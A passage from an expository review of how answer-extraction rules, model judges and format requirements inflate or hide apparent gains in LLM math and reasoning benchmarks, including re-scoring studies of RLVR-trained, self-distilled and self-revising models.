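| Qwen-3 14B | 99.0% | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 71.2% | 58.7% | 77.6% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 44.3% | 45.5% | 80.1% |
| BLEURT | 26.4% | 39.6% | 80.0% |

BERT-as-a-Judge is the group's own small classifier, which takes a question, a response and the answer key and estimates the probability that the response is correct. BLEURT, an older measure of text similarity, seems to have rejected nearly everything, so the scores in its row are roughly what a judge would get by marking every response wrong. On AIME 2024 that is 80.0%, because the models solved only about a fifth of the problems.

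The pattern-based scorer's 87.7% accuracy on AIME is therefore worse than it looks. If the 12.3% of responses where it disagrees with the labels are all correct answers marked wrong, it rejected about three fifths of the correct answers, compared with 44% on MATH, where its accuracy is much lower. Most of the errors probably are of this kind, since the scorer lowered the average mathematics score of each of the 13 models for which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues list the change.

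Using the small classifier only when the pattern finds no answer raises accuracy on the mathematics tests from 87.3% to 89.9%, while using it on every response gives 93.9%. The fallback misses most of the errors the classifier could correct because the pattern finds an answer in those cases, so the classifier is never used.

The classifier was trained on about a million labels from the same Nemotron model that produced the reference labels, so its results may partly reflect biases common to both sets. It did nearly as well on responses from model families left out of its training, but that doesn't remove the dependence on Nemotron. Its accuracy in mathematics was the same when the question was left out of its input. Without the question, a judge can't check whether an answer had to be factored, so either such requirements are rare or the labels don't account for them.

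A judge's accuracy depends on how researchers use it. Yu and colleagues measured 86.3% accuracy for JudgeLM 33B in mathematics, about twice what Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found on GSM8K and MATH. JudgeLM gives a score from 1 to 10, and the second group counted anything above 5 as correct. Different prompts, thresholds or responses could contribute to the difference.

Checks against people have led other projects to opposite choices. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a European language model, compares patterns and model judges with 1,200 human judgments, 300 of them on GSM8K, and gives the comparison as its reason for using model judges. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that its model judge gave too much credit on multiple-choice questions, so it used exact matching there instead. Its patterns failed to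 find an option in only 1.5% of 345,600 responses. Both choices may be right for their own data, so the check is worth repeating for each new combination of models and questions.

### Unreadable responses and the denominator

Many papers check their own extractor on a small sample. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as adding, dividing and sorting numbers. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues checked their extractor by hand on 500 responses and report a 98.7% success rate and 0.9% false positives, which they define as incorrect extractions.

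The source of the 98.7% is unclear. That share of 500 responses is 493.5, which isn't a whole number. The paper also reports the success rate of each of the extractor's four stages and the share of responses each handled, which give a weighted average of about 92%. Elsewhere, it gives the same 98.7% for more than 5,000 responses and for 2.1 million.

The extractor also uses the correct answer to decide what to extract. In division tasks it accepts a number only if it is close to the true quotient, and in sorting tasks it accepts only a correctly sorted list. A wrong quotient therefore counts as unreadable, and Srivastava and colleagues say they leave unreadable responses out of the accuracy calculation. If the extractor works as described, a model that got one division right and 99 wrong could score 100% on that task.

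Even with a better extractor, leaving out responses it can't parse changes what the score measures. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 problems. The extractor can parse all of A's responses, of which 700 are right, but only 600 of B's, of which 480 are right.

| Treatment of unreadable responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 70% | 48% |
| Leave them out | 70% | 80% |

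Model B moves from far behind to well ahead. Its 80% covers only the responses that the extractor could read, and these may be the easier ones, so the two models are no longer taking the same test. If the extractor is right about every answer it does read, then

extraction rate × *c* ≤ committed-answer accuracy ≤ extraction rate × *c* + (1 − extraction rate)

where *c* is the share of extracted answers that are correct. For model B, the limits are 48% and 88%. An evaluator who reports the extraction rate along with either score lets readers calculate this range, and reading a random sample of the 400 responses would narrow it.

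Srivastava and colleagues justify the exclusion by describing the failures. The model gave contradictory answers in 47% of them, buried the answer in very long text in 31%, and produced something like endless repetition in 22%. They attribute these failures to the model rather than the extractor. That seems to be a reason to count them as wrong, except perhaps when a buried answer is correct.

Leaving out responses with no answer makes more sense for other purposes. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) also drops them, but it is measuring whether a model gives the same answer each time it repeats a task, where a run with no answer can't be compared with the others.

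*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (Powers, Seum and Slhoub, 2026) counts unreadable responses as wrong and reports how many there were. Its results show that a high extraction rate can be misleading. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered 644 eighth-grade problems. The extractor found something in all but one response, yet only 2.5% were correct. In functions, geometry and statistics, Phi-3 got none of 293 problems right, even though it scored 10.4% on a harder set about probability and statistics.

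In their abstract, Powers and colleagues take the low rate of extraction failures as a sign that the model's answers were wrong. But the extractor tries looser patterns until it finds something, so it could have picked the wrong text from many responses and still reported almost no failures. They later acknowledge that an unsuitable prompt format might be responsible and that they didn't read the responses. Reading twenty of them would probably have shown whether extraction was the problem.

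Evaluators sometimes adjust the extractor for particular models. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) scored five models on MATH-500 and used a more elaborate extractor for two of them, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. They say that this made the evaluation more accurate but don't describe a check against labels. Using different extractors can be fair if they are about equally accurate on the models they score. Without labels, though, an evaluator can't tell whether a change fixes extraction errors or just makes the extractor more lenient.

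### Errors in the answer key

Comparing a scorer with human or model readers doesn't usually reveal mistakes in the answer key, because the readers use the same key. If the key is wrong, even a perfect scorer will deny credit to a model that solves the problem and credit one that reaches the same wrong answer as the key.

The error rate that Cobbe and colleagues estimated for GSM8K would mean about 22 faulty test problems, more than the 13 that separate a score of 97% from one of 98%. Ambiguous questions cause similar trouble, since a model can give a reasonable answer that isn't in the key.

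To fix errors in an answer key, people need to re-examine the questions, as experts did for the 5,700 questions in MMLU-Redux. Evaluators can then rescore saved responses with the corrected key.

### Should following the format count?

Scorers sometimes disagree even when none of them has misread the response. Evaluators differ on whether to give credit when a response clearly states the correct answer but omits the marker that the prompt asked for.

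*Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a response as wrong if its extractor can't find an answer, on the grounds that the model hasn't followed the instructions. The model gets up to three further attempts, which makes this strict rule more forgiving in practice.

The best argument for strictness is that other software often reads a model's output. If a program needs a number in a particular place and the model puts it elsewhere, the program can't use it, however good the working. The prompt states the requirement, so every model has the same chance to meet it. A strict rule is also easy to publish and reproduce, and it leaves evaluators little room to adjust the extractor until a favoured model does well.

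Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability but argue that it shouldn't distort measurements of mathematical reasoning. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of small models, says that public evaluation programs may miss correct answers because their extractors are too restrictive, and uses an internal program instead. The concern is reasonable, but developers benefit from higher scores, and outsiders can't inspect an internal program.

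The strongest argument for leniency is that benchmark formats are arbitrary. Hardly any software outside benchmarks needs four hash signs before a number. A developer who does need a fixed format can enforce it or use a second call to the model to convert the answer. Failures on one benchmark may not even predict failures on another, since Llama-3 70B had very different failure rates on GSM8K and MATH. A strict mathematics score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model would work with other software.

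Yu and colleagues take leniency further and object to counting even an irrelevant response as an error, because the purpose is to test knowledge and reasoning. That goes too far, since a model that writes about something else hasn't committed to an answer or shown that it can solve the problem.

The obvious compromise is to report both accuracy and instruction following, as Srivastava and colleagues do. The two figures often differ. Phi-3-mini followed the instructions in 96.6% of its responses but had an accuracy of only 35.8%, while Qwen3-1.7B followed them in 86.5% and had an accuracy of 70.2%. The excluded responses make the accuracy figures uncertain, but the gap between the models is large.

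Two separate percentages still don't show how many responses are both correct and in the right format, so it is better to report that share as well. In this invented example, a strict scorer can't tell two quite different models apart:

| Share of responses | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct committed answer | 85% | 73% |
| Requested format | 84% | 97% |
| Both | 72% | 72% |

Model C is better at mathematics than model D, and a program that converts its answers could raise its share of usable answers to close to 85%. The same program would raise model D's share by at most one percentage point.

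## Re-scoring models before and after training or revision

Researchers can save a model's responses from before and after training and grade both sets with several scorers. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Zhou did this for CRISP, a training method that shortens a reasoning model's responses. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B answered each MATH-500 problem eight times before training and eight times after 100 steps. Zhou graded both sets with the same three scorers already compared on the untrained models.

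| Model | Scorer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Answer:" line only | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | "Answer:" line, then box | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Answer:" line only | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Answer:" line, then box | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Math-Verify | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.5 |

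For the smaller model, the same responses show a gain of 66.4 points, a gain of 7.6 or a loss of 3.4.

### When scoring errors cancel

A flawed scorer might seem harmless here, because it grades both versions of the model by the same rules. But its errors cancel only if they change both scores by the same number of points. Measured accuracy is committed-answer accuracy plus the scorer's net bias (false credit minus missed credit), so subtracting one measurement from the other gives

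measured gain = gain in committed-answer accuracy + (net bias after − net bias before)

Suppose a model gives the right answer on 60% of problems both before and after training. If the scorer fails to credit right answers on 25% of all problems before training and 5% afterwards, measured accuracy rises from 35% to 55%, although the model solves no more problems than before.

A scorer can misstate the gain even if it fails at the same rate on both versions. If it misses a tenth of the correct answers from each, and true accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the measured scores are 45% and 72%. The measured gain is 27 points instead of 30 because the better model has more correct answers for the scorer to miss.

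Committed-answer accuracy is usually unknown, since nobody has read all the responses. A practical substitute is a common extractor, which accepts an answer in any of the places where either version tends to write it. Lyu uses one in *Same Answer, New Box* to split a gain into two parts:

reported gain = gain under the common extractor + format gain

If *h* is the extractor behind the reported figure and *c* is the common one, then

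format gain = [acc(trained, *h*) − acc(base, *h*)] − [acc(trained, *c*) − acc(base, *c*)]

The format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain. These equations hold by definition, even if the common extractor is inaccurate, so the split is informative only if that extractor is about equally accurate on both models.

Zhou recommends applying one scorer to both versions of a model. This prevents the worst comparisons, since mixing scorers in the table could give Qwen3-8B anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 74. But every row of the table already uses one scorer for both versions, and some rows still show an improvement after training while others don't. The scorer also has to be able to parse the answer formats that both versions use.

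### How CRISP changed the answers

CRISP uses a model instructed to be concise as the teacher and the same model without that instruction as the student. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's and uses no answer key. After training, the average Qwen3-8B response to a MATH-500 problem fell from about 4,900 tokens to about 2,050.

The format of the final answers also changed. According to Zhou, Qwen3 drops LaTeX decoration before content when a prompt asks it to be concise, and the student learns this style. The student writes 1/2 where the untrained model wrote `\dfrac{1}{2}`, and many of its responses end without a box, using only the "Answer:" line that the prompt had already requested.

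Zhou explains the jump under the first scorer by the plainer notation, but the table points mainly to the "Answer:" line. Before training, letting the scorer fall back on a box added 59.6 points to Qwen3-8B's accuracy. After training, it added only 0.7. About 59 points of the gain therefore came from answers that had been in a box and were now on the requested line. The gap between the second scorer and Math-Verify also shrank, from 18.2 points to 7.3, and there plainer notation is a likely cause. Adding the change under Math-Verify gives the whole gain:

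58.9 + 10.9 − 3.4 = 66.4

The loss under Math-Verify is probably also an extraction problem. When an "Answer:" line contains no LaTeX, Math-Verify by default extracts only numbers and arithmetic expressions, so it finds nothing in "Answer: Evelyn" or in a bare option letter. Zhou therefore added a second pass that wraps the text after "Answer:" in `\boxed{}` and runs Math-Verify again. A response gets credit if either pass matches the key.

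The second pass recovered 129 of the trained 8B model's 4,000 responses and 219 of the trained 14B model's, but raised the untrained models' scores by at most 0.73 points. With both passes, the 8B model's loss shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.9 points, and the 14B model's loss becomes a gain of 1.2 to 1.9 points. A two-pass scorer can also overcount correct responses, because a response that boxes one answer and writes another on its last line is marked correct if either matches.

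These results cast doubt on the first claims about the method. The original abstract of *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* reported that shorter responses raised MATH-500 accuracy by 9 to 16 points, and argued that much of what reasoning models write is harmful because errors compound with every unnecessary token. A later model card, *CRISP*, by pb09204048, reports scores from a scorer that accepts either format. Qwen3-8B scores 95.7% before and after training, and Qwen3-14B rises from 93.0% to 95.2% or 96.3%, depending on how the teacher's instruction was worded.

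The scorer is the most likely explanation for the rest of the original gain, since Zhou's second scorer gives gains of a similar size to the original ones. This isn't proof, because the checkpoints and settings may differ. On AIME 2025, the model card shows Qwen3-8B falling from 70.4% to 65.8% or 58.8% after training. That test has only 30 problems, but the drop suggests that some of the deleted reasoning was useful.

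Re-scoring can't correct for a prompt that suits one version of a model better than another. Sang and colleagues tested untrained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with long reasoning switched off. It scored 80.5% when told to box its answer, 78.7% with no format instruction, and 60.4% when told to write an "Answer:" line. Boxed answers that the scorer missed explained only part of the drop. Across MATH-500 and two AIME sets, counting those answers raised the model's accuracy with the "Answer:" prompt from 55.2% to 64.8%, still below the roughly 74% it reached with the box prompt.

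Sang and colleagues think the unfamiliar instruction also made the reasoning worse, but some of the difference may come from the stricter comparison rule in their scorer for the "Answer:" prompt. If they are right, a model trained on that prompt could improve just by getting used to the instruction. Using the same extractor before and after training would still count this as a real gain.

### Seven pairs of base and RLVR-trained models

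Developers often test a model trained on mathematics in other subjects and take a higher score as a sign that its reasoning skills transfer. Lyu measured how much of such gains comes from format, using seven pairs of released models, each made up of a base model and a version trained directly from it with RLVR. Six of the trained models come from the SimpleRL releases and one from Open-Reasoner-Zero. The base models are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, two of which appear in two pairs each.

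All the models answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks. Four were mathematical: MATH-500, GSM8K, AQuA-RAT and SAT-Math. The others were MMLU, MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks). Of the two prompts, one asked for the answer in a box and the other didn't specify a format. The models always chose the most likely next token and could write at most 2,048 tokens.

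Lyu copied nine extractors from six public code repositories. Four of the extractors can read multiple-choice answers. Two read the last boxed answer, one generally tries the box before looking for a letter in the text, and one looks for a line such as "Answer: B".

Lyu's common extractor looks first for a letter in a box, and then for a letter after "answer is" or "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, the response counts as wrong.

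One ARC-Challenge question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model in one pair, closes by stating in plain text that the answer is "B) 5 m/s", while the trained version puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gives credit only to the trained model. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the same responses from this pair produce very different gains:

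| Extractor | Gain after training |
|---|---|
| "Answer: X" line | −1.8 |
| Box, then a letter in the text | +1.0 |
| Lyu's common extractor | +9.8 |
| Last box (two extractors) | +30.6 |

With either box extractor, the format gain is 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. The true share may be closer to 100%. The common extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Many of the 56 had the right option written out in full on its own line, such as "B) The dog becomes ill", which the extractor's rules don't cover. When language models graded responses to a sample of 80 questions from this test, the base and trained models both scored 90.0%.

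### The 82% result

Lyu's main result covers the three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. Each comparison uses one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one copied extractor. Lyu pooled only comparisons in which the reported gain was clearly positive and the common extractor could read at least half of each model's responses, with the two rates within 20 percentage points of each other. Of the study's 616 comparisons, 46 are on these three benchmarks and meet both conditions. They come from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models.

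The mean gain falls from 22.5 points as reported to 4.0 points under the common extractor. The format share is therefore 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. This interval accounts for the sampling of questions but not of models.

Selecting comparisons with clear gains makes the typical gain look larger. Across all 100 readable comparisons, the mean reported gain is 7.5 points, of which 1.6 remain under the common extractor. Format still accounts for 79% of the gain, so the selection affects the size of the gains much more than the share due to format.

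The cause is that trained models box their answers more often than base models do. Among responses that the common extractor could read, 26.6% from base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% from trained models. The gap widens to 34.7% against 81.9% on questions where neither model reached the token limit, so truncation doesn't explain it. Asking for a box reduces the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the trained models follow the request more often.

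The result also depends on the extractor. The format share is 85% and 83% for the two box extractors, but 56% for the one that also reads letters in the text. The box extractors account for 89% of the reported gain in the pool, so the overall result mostly reflects them.

Lyu had two Claude models read 2,720 responses each and used a third to settle disagreements. The Claude models saw the question and one response, but not the answer key or the name of the model that wrote the response. When their readings replace the common extractor's, 77% of the reported gain is format gain. They agreed with the common extractor on 98.6% of the responses where it found an answer. Where it found none, the answer they read was correct more often for trained models than for base models, so the extractor had slightly understated the benefit of training. The sample is too small to show whether 77% differs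 from the common extractor's 82%, and nobody has checked the readings by hand.

### Mathematics and larger models

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the format gain almost disappears for extractors that read boxes. Both base and trained models included a box in 96% to 97% of the responses that the common extractor could read. In the comparisons that met Lyu's conditions, the mean gain was 9.7 points with the box extractors and 9.6 with the common extractor.

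A bad extractor can also understate the gain, as two that take the last number do. One gives a gain of 9.1 points where the common extractor gives 11.9, and the other gives 7.3 where the common extractor gives 9.9, so the format gain is negative in both cases.

Mathematics training can still produce a format gain when models don't box their answers consistently. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR while limiting what its weights could reveal about any training problem. A control model had the same training without the reward signal. On MATH, the rewarded model was 2.65 points more accurate than the control, but the difference fell to 1.34 points with a scorer that also credits correct answers outside a box. About half of the advantage was therefore format gain, though the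 rewarded model remained ahead under the second scorer in every repeat of the experiment.

The results for AQuA-RAT are inconclusive. Lyu groups it with SAT-Math, and only ten comparisons on the two tests meet the conditions. Their mean reported gain falls from 18.5 points to 5.3, a format share of 71%. Including every readable comparison lowers the share to 20%, and leaving out one pair of models can change the 71% to anywhere from 37% to 83%. So it isn't clear whether the large format gains elsewhere come from unfamiliar subjects or from the multiple-choice format.

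Lyu also tested a pair with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a different RLVR recipe. The format share for this pair is 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The pair also differs from the others in its training recipe and developer, so size may not explain the low share.

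When the prompt asked for a box, the 32-billion-parameter base model wrote one in 99.2% of its responses, which left little room for a format gain. The agreement under the other prompt, which was used in seven of the nine comparisons, is less reassuring. One box extractor could extract answers from at most 3% of the base model's responses and 12% to 19% of the trained model's, and it reported gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points. The common extractor could read most of both models' responses and found gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points. The gains happen to be similar even though they come from different sets of answers, so a format share near zero doesn't show that the original extractor worked.

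### Limits of the split

The format share can change greatly with the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one of its trained versions on MMLU, it was 88% and 86% with the two main prompts but 31% with an earlier one. With the earlier prompt, the common extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's responses and 24% of the trained model's. The answers it found were about equally accurate for the two models (55.8% and 56.7%), so most of the remaining gain came from the trained model stating an answer more often. That is a real improvement if the responses with no extracted answer contained no final answer, but it doesn't show better reasoning.

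The common extractor can also fail more often on the trained model. In a small test of a Llama-3.1-8B pair, it extracted answers from 80 of the base model's 100 responses but only 53 of the trained model's. Measured accuracy fell by 19 points after training, even though accuracy among the extracted answers rose slightly. Lyu's main result includes only pairs with similar extraction rates, so it excludes this one.

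The most important limit is that Lyu didn't split any published gain. The responses came from Lyu's own prompts, and the repositories behind the extractors that read boxes first don't use those extractors that way on these benchmarks. The SimpleRL developers had reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. On Lyu's responses to the box prompt, the trained model scored 3.8 points higher than the original under the common extractor, 31.8 points higher under a box extractor and 12.2 points lower under the one that also reads letters. None of these differences matches the published gain of 18.6 points.

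The 82% shouldn't be applied to the developers' figures, because they used their own prompt, random sampling and a scorer based on the third of those extractors. Nearly all of the evidence also comes from three pairs of Qwen models in one family of releases.

### When a model revises its own answer

Similar errors can occur without any training. In self-revision, a model answers a question, reviews its answer without outside help and gives a final one. A rise in accuracy after this review does not necessarily mean that the model has corrected its mistakes.

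Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested this on 29 combinations of models and tasks, including different review prompts for the same task. The models were Gemma-4-12B and four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. In the main review prompt, used for up to two rounds after each answer, they told the model to fix any errors in its reasoning and otherwise keep its answer.

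They then sorted the responses by whether the extractor could find the initial answer, the revised answer, both or neither. This gives an exact split:

change in accuracy = content margin + recovered answers − lost answers

The content margin is the share of responses that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, counting only responses whose initial and revised answers are both readable. Recovered answers are correct revisions of responses whose initial answer was unreadable, and lost answers are correct initial answers whose revision was unreadable. All three are shares of all responses. If neither answer is readable, the response is scored wrong both times, so its score doesn't change.

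Among the 29 combinations, revision raised accuracy most for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU. The gain was 14.5 points, of which 13.8 came from recovered answers and 0.7 was the content margin. On MATH, the same model gained 10.3 points with a content margin of zero. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of initial answers were unreadable, the format effect was usually larger than the content margin, by a median of 5.5 points.

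### The same revisions under two prompts

In an earlier version of the experiment, revision often appeared to hurt accuracy. The prompts asked for `#### <answer>`, and models sometimes copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. The review prompt also led them to redo the whole solution, which could use up the token limit before they reached the marker. The new version included a worked example, asked for a short revision and raised the token limit. The table shows the effect of revision in points. The format columns give recovered minus lost answers.

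| Model and task | Old prompt, total | Old prompt, format | New prompt, total | New prompt, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8B, MMLU | 0.0 | −0.7 | +2.0 | +4.3 |
| 2B, ARC | −13.7 | −13.3 | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| 2B, GSM8K | −21.3 | −12.3 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +8.0 | +10.3 |
| 4B, ARC | +8.0 | +5.8 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
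| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, changing the prompt turned a 6.8-point loss from revision into a 1.0-point gain, while the content margin stayed at −0.3. The old prompt had made many revised answers unreadable. With the new prompt, the remaining unreadable answers were mostly initial ones, which revision could replace with readable ones.

Chen and colleagues overstate the effect of format when they attribute essentially the entire swing to it. Harm turned into gain in only three of the eight rows. For the smallest model on ARC, a slight gain became a loss, and the content margin fell from +4.4 to −4.7 points. That change may come partly from extraction errors, because the old multiple-choice extractor could pick up any letter standing alone in unfinished reasoning. The content margin shows only that the extractor found something both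 times, not that it found the committed answers.

Chen and colleagues excluded any combination in which 25% or more of either the initial or the revised answers were unreadable, which left 29 of 31. They added this rule after auditing their first results and seeing the failures, so the remaining combinations are not an independent test. If anything, the rule probably works against their conclusion, since it removes the combinations with the most extraction failures.

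They also ran five tests on two much larger models, and four of those tests break the rule. Accuracy rose by 8.0 to 27.5 points, and the content margin was zero in all five.

### Forcing a readable answer

A recovered answer may be new, because the model may have changed its answer during revision as well as written it in a readable form. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping the text of the original and revised responses and adding a short phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" to each. They then used constrained decoding to allow only an option letter or, on GSM8K, a number. This gave every response a readable answer, so they could again compare accuracy before and after revision.

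They measured how far the new result moved towards the content margin:

gap closed = 1 − |forced change − content margin| / |original change − content margin|

For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, which closes 67% of the gap. Chen and colleagues report a median of 71% across eight combinations, but in their table that is the median of only the six in which at least 8% of initial answers were unreadable. Those six range from 55% to 85%. In the other two, the gap closed completely and fewer than 8% of initial answers were unreadable.

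The remaining 5.3 points could mean that the content margin misses some real improvement. They could also come from the forced answer, because adding a phrase and generating another token makes the model answer again. If the initial response stopped partway through its working, the forced letter is a guess from an unfinished solution, while the revision may have had room to finish. The gain would then be real but would come from the extra tokens rather than from finding a mistake.

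A test that takes less compute than full revision supports a mixed explanation. Chen and colleagues appended "Therefore, my final answer is" to the unreadable initial responses and let the model write up to 32 more tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, this recovered the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for full revision, so the model had evidently already done most of the work of solving these problems. But on MMLU, the continuation recovered 41% and full revision 56%, so revision seems to have contributed something there. Chen and colleagues ran these tests with the older prompts, and they changed the parser after looking at its failures.

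The smaller models did change their readable answers, usually for the worse. In five of the six combinations with the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models, the content margin was between −2.3 and −5.3 points. The method therefore does not automatically produce a near-zero margin.

Chen and colleagues also tried a published revision method that requires the answer to appear between double hash signs. Qwen uses the same signs for Markdown headings, which caused extraction errors. On GSM8K, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.2% after revision, even though its content margin was +0.5 points.

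In their MATH results, the errors did cancel. The original comparison rule matched strings. A symbolic checker accepted another 92 (about 28%) of the 4-billion-parameter model's 326 responses with two readable answers, but the content margin stayed the same to three decimal places. The model had rarely changed its answer or notation during revision, so the string comparison had rejected the same correct answers before and after revision.

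## Training experiments that vary the answer marker

Scoring saved responses with two extractors can show that a gain depends on the extractor, but not what caused the gain during training. To find the cause, researchers have to change the training. Some have rewarded a model for writing a box, whatever was in it. Others have trained copies of the same model on different answer markers and compared the results.

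### Rewarding any box

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance (half of all responses) | +21.4 |
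| Anything inside `\boxed{}` | +13.8 |

The box reward, which didn't check whether answers were correct, gave about half the gain of the true reward. Rewarding boxes can also change other aspects of a model's solutions, so this result doesn't establish that half of the true reward's gain was format gain.

Better formatting could in principle explain the whole 13.8-point gain. Before training, the scorer could extract an answer from only 78.9% of the responses. If the other responses were correct as often, making their answers extractable would have added about 13 points.

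Shao and colleagues favour another explanation, that training made the model write code more often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in its working, although it can't run the code and has to predict the output itself. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After 150 steps with the box reward, 93% contained code. The model now got 110 more problems right, and 83 of those came from problems where it had switched from plain language to code.

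Shao and colleagues then rewarded a box only if the response didn't contain the word "python", and the gain disappeared. This suggests that the code mattered, but discouraging code also steers the model away from its more accurate approach, and the lost accuracy could hide a gain from the extra boxes. The plain-language responses may also have been the ones that lacked boxes in the first place. Re-scoring the saved responses with a lenient extractor would help separate these explanations, but Shao and colleagues don't report doing so.

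The "half" figure also depends on when training stops. At step 150, the box reward had raised accuracy by 22.0 points, about three quarters of the 28.8-point gain from the true reward.

The random reward is even harder to explain, since it contains no information about format or mathematics. Shao and colleagues attribute its effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of training. Their upper limit is 20% above the starting probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.85 never reaches it, because 20% more would be 1.02. They argue that this favours whatever the model already does often, such as writing code. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

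*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, treats the question as open. Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The untrained model is also unusually sensitive to its prompt. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler before each question, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, a larger gain than 300 steps of the box reward produced. The share of readable responses rose by only about five points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute the starting scores in this and several other studies. On OLMo2-7B, a model from a different developer, only the true reward produced a significant gain, so we can't assume the 13.8-point gain is typical.

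### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem, then did the same with other problems. One problem asks what wind speed produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key has 12.8. Before training, the model already reached the cube root most of the time, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70.

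Nearly all the problems that Wang and colleagues tried gave gains of around 30 points or more on MATH-500, including this one, from which it seems unlikely that a model could learn much mathematics. The exceptions were problems on which the model rarely earned a reward. Training on one of the other problems alone raised accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as training on about 1,200 problems.

Much of this gain came from formatting. According to the final abstract, 8.6 of the 37.6 points came from improvement beyond format correction, which leaves 29.0 points, or 77%, for format. Averaged across six mathematics benchmarks, 7.0 of the 18.1 points were beyond format correction. Wang and colleagues found that format accounted for a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set of problems, so the result isn't specific to training on one problem.

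As *Same Answer, New Box* notes, Wang and colleagues also found that a reward for format alone recovered most of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B belongs to the same family as the code-writing model in *Spurious Rewards* and also does better with code, so the format reward may have changed how it solved problems as well as where it wrote the answers. If so, 77% overstates the share of the gain that came from extraction alone. In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained the model only to produce more varied text. MATH-500 accuracy still rose by 27.4 points.

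### One training run, several gains

Chang and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on the answer marker. They trained four small open models on GSM8K problems for 100 steps. They prompted the models to put the answer after `####` and rewarded a response only if the correct number appeared there.

They then scored the test responses from before and after training. Their strict scorer uses only the number after `####`. The lenient one also uses that number, but takes the last number in the response if it finds nothing after `####`.

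| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Math-Verify gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +64.3 | +4.6 | +3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +31.3 | +5.2 | +4.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +19.9 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | +13.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 93% of the gain measured by the strict scorer disappears under the lenient scorer. The untrained model could already solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the answer after `####`.

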